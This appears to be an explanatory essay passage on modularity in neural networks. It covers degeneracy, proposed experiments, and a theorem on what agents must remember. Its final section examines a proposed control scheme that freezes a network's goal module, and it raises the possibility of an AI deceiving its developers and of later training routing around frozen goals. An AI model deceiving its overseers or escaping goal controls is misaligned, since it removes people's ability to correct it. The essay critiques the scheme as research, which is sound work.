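In the first case, each dependence among the activities adds one free direction for each unit in the next layer. Suppose four units feed into three, with 12 weights between them. If the four activities are *x*, *x*, *y* and *y*, they contain only two independent signals, so there are (4 − 2) × 3 = 6 free directions. The activities *x* + *y*, *x* − *y*, *x* + 2*y* and 2*x* + *y* also contain only two independent signals, so they leave six free directions too. The number of free directions depends on how many independent signals there are, whether or not separate units carry them.

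Units that switch together add free directions because the network can mix their signals and unmix them in the next layer. A group of *s* such units adds s² directions if the signals entering them are independent. Four units give 4 directions if they all switch at different times, 8 if they switch in two groups of two, and 16 if they all switch together. Two modules could therefore be more degenerate than the same number of unrelated units, provided that the units within each module switch together. But a layer whose units all switch together is more degenerate still, and it need not be modular.

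Bushnaq and colleagues proved that this freedom can be turned into sparseness. For each free direction that comes from dependent activities or synchronised units, one can rewrite the network so that at least one more pair of signals in neighbouring layers doesn't interact. This links solution volume to internal structure, but the sparseness appears in the rewritten network rather than among the original units, and sparseness alone doesn't guarantee modules.

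Their argument that modular networks tend to be more degenerate is heuristic, as they say, although they used it to design a method of searching for modules. The last claim needed to connect the biological arguments to gradient descent is therefore still a conjecture. A later method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) looks for directions in which the weights are free to change on only some inputs. This may suit modules better, since the weights used for arithmetic might be free to change while a model processes poetry, even if no weights are free to change across all its training data.

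### The ten proposed experiments

In June 2022, the AI Safety Camp team published a list of ten experiments that it hoped other people would run. The team had more theories than results, and only one member was writing code for experiments. None of the five posts listed on the project's page is a report on the list. Other researchers have since run something close to a few of the experiments, though apparently not because of the list.

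| Proposed experiment | What has been done |
|---|---|
| Train image networks on changing goals with shared subgoals | There seems to be no published test |
| Compare the basins of modular and non-modular solutions | The team said that early results on the retina task fitted its prediction, but gave no figures |
| Repeat Kashtan and Alon's logic-circuit experiment | The team had not done this |
| Compare a plain connection cost with one that depends on distance | Liu and colleagues ran a close version |
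| Use subtasks that have to be done one after another | There seems to be no direct test |
| Check whether larger networks are more modular | Wu and Gu varied the size of small recurrent networks |
| Measure modularity before training | Li and Li measured shared neurons, but not wiring |
| Add fresh noise to inputs and labels | Qian and colleagues added noise to the units instead |
| Compare different measures on the same small networks | The team found early signs that they disagree |
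| Build tools for visualising broad basins | The team had not reported any |

The experiment on the breadth of basins matters most for whether the biological arguments carry over to gradient descent, but its current status is unsatisfying. A proper version would train many networks on one task, select those that perform equally well, and check whether the more modular ones tolerate larger changes to their weights. It would also need to control for idle units and for the overall size of the weights. The second control is especially important in ReLU networks, where rescaling a unit's weights can make a basin look narrower without changing what the network does.

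The team suspected that large networks might be modular because an optimiser can't handle interactions among so many weights without splitting them into groups. Wu and Gu's results are evidence against this, but their networks were too small to tell us much about networks with billions of weights.

Measures of modularity can disagree, so a theorem proved for one might be false for another. The team reported that one measure could find significant modularity in a network where another found none. It also relayed Filan's remark that his group's experiments, when repeated with a different measure, had found no more modularity than expected by chance.

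### A theorem about what agents must remember

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proved several selection theorems, including one about modularity, for agents that can observe only part of their environment. In a post of the same name about the paper, Nayebi credits Wentworth's account of biological modularity as its inspiration. In *Evolution of Modularity*, Wentworth had summed up the theory of changing goals by saying that a system's modularity evolves to match that of its environment.

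Nayebi's agents have to place bets. A tester names a sequence of actions and a possible outcome, and the agent bets on whether the outcome would follow. The agent's regret is the proportion by which its success rate falls short of the best possible one:

regret = 1 − (agent's success rate / best possible success rate).

The agent can use its past observations and actions only through its memory, so it has to bet the same way after any two histories that leave its memory in the same state.

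Suppose a robot faces a closed door. In one history it heard the lock click, and the door has a 10% chance of opening. In the other it heard nothing, and the chance is 90%. The door looks the same in both cases. A robot that remembers whether the lock clicked can win 90% of its bets on whether the door will open, while one that forgets will win 50% on average across the two histories. The forgetful robot's regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. An agent with low average regret therefore can't have forgotten many distinctions of this kind.

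The result on modularity applies the same reasoning to tests that fall into separate blocks, such as tests about doors and tests about batteries. It makes the following assumptions:

- The blocks don't overlap, and each has some probability of supplying the next test.
- Each block contains tests for which two histories with the same latest observation call for opposite bets.
- The right bets in those cases are better than a coin flip by at least a margin γ, which is 0.4 in the door example.

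For a block with probability *p*, let *q* be the chance that a random pair of histories and a random test from that block call for opposite bets but leave the memory in the same state. Then

q ≤ 2 × average regret / (p × c), where c = 4γ / (1 + 2γ).

If γ is 0.4, then *c* is about 0.89. With an average regret of 0.01 and a block that supplies half the tests, *q* can be at most about 4.5%. For a block that supplies only 1% of the tests, the formula gives a limit of 225%, which does not constrain *q*, so an agent can do well on average while forgetting everything that matters only to rare tests.

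Nayebi's theorem doesn't assume that the agent is perfect or that it always makes the same choice in the same situation. It also doesn't depend on how the agent came to be, so it applies equally to agents produced by evolution and by gradient descent. In this respect it is more general than any of the biological models.

Because the theorem is so general, it constrains only what the memory must distinguish. A robot that has to remember whether the door is locked and whether its battery is charged could store these facts in two separate switches, or in a single dial with four positions, one for each combination. Both memories allow perfect bets, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the switches. Nayebi's result on agents with similar memories has the same limitation. It shows only that their memories are the same up to a reversible recoding, and the dial is a reversible recoding of the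 switches.

The blocks also imply less about modularity than the term "informational modularity" suggests. The bound would still apply if the tests were divided into two blocks at random, with doors and batteries in both, as long as each block contained the required tests. In effect, an agent that does well overall must remember what it needs for each common group of tests. This is a selection theorem, but it implies neither sparse wiring nor a division of labour between units. Predicting modules would require a further reason for training to produce switches rather than dials, such as a penalty on connections or activity.

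### Finding a goal and freezing it

The AI Safety Camp team hoped that modularity might eventually help people control an AI system's goals. People seem to keep their goals partly separate from their beliefs about the world, and the team wondered whether trained agents do the same. If an agent's goal were a module, researchers might be able to find, inspect and perhaps change it.

The team sketched how this could work. Developers would first train a system while it was too weak to do serious harm or deceive them, correcting its goals by trial and error. They would then locate the part of the network that contained the goals and freeze its weights. They would keep training the rest of the network until the system was far more capable than any person. Throughout this second stage, they would have to arrange the training so that using the frozen goals always worked better than learning new ones.

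The team wrote that it highly doubted the plan would work. It offered the plan to illustrate why basic research on selection might matter, and said people understood agents and selection far too poorly to start outlining real strategies.

One reason for doubt is that a network can be modular without having a goal module. For example, a climate-control system could have one module that turns on the heating below 19°C and another that turns on the cooling above 21°C. The two work independently and together keep a room at about 20°C, but neither represents that target, and changing it would mean adjusting both. Likewise, a language model could have separate neurons for grammar and physics while whatever determines its aims is spread across all of them.

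Even if a system had a goal module, freezing it might not preserve the goal. Suppose the climate-control system did store its target as the number 20, and its developers froze that number. If later training changed the rest of the system to measure temperature in Fahrenheit, the frozen 20 would mean about −7°C. A module's meaning depends on how other parts use its output, and later training can still change those parts. They could also learn to ignore the module. So the plan needs the second stage of training to keep favouring the frozen goals, which may be as hard as giving the system the right goals to begin with.

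The team proposed training an agent to move around a simple two-dimensional world, with an objective that kept changing while the navigation skills it needed stayed the same. By the logic of the retina experiments, the theory of changing goals suggests that the agent might develop one module for navigation and another for the current objective. The theory gives no reason to expect this division if the objective never changes.

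Even if the experiment worked, the separate part might hold whatever objective the agent currently has, rather than encode a particular one. If the agent learned what to aim for from instructions or its surroundings, that part's activity would represent the current objective, and its weights would only determine how the agent read and used it. Freezing the weights would then preserve the agent's ability to take on an objective without fixing which one it took on.
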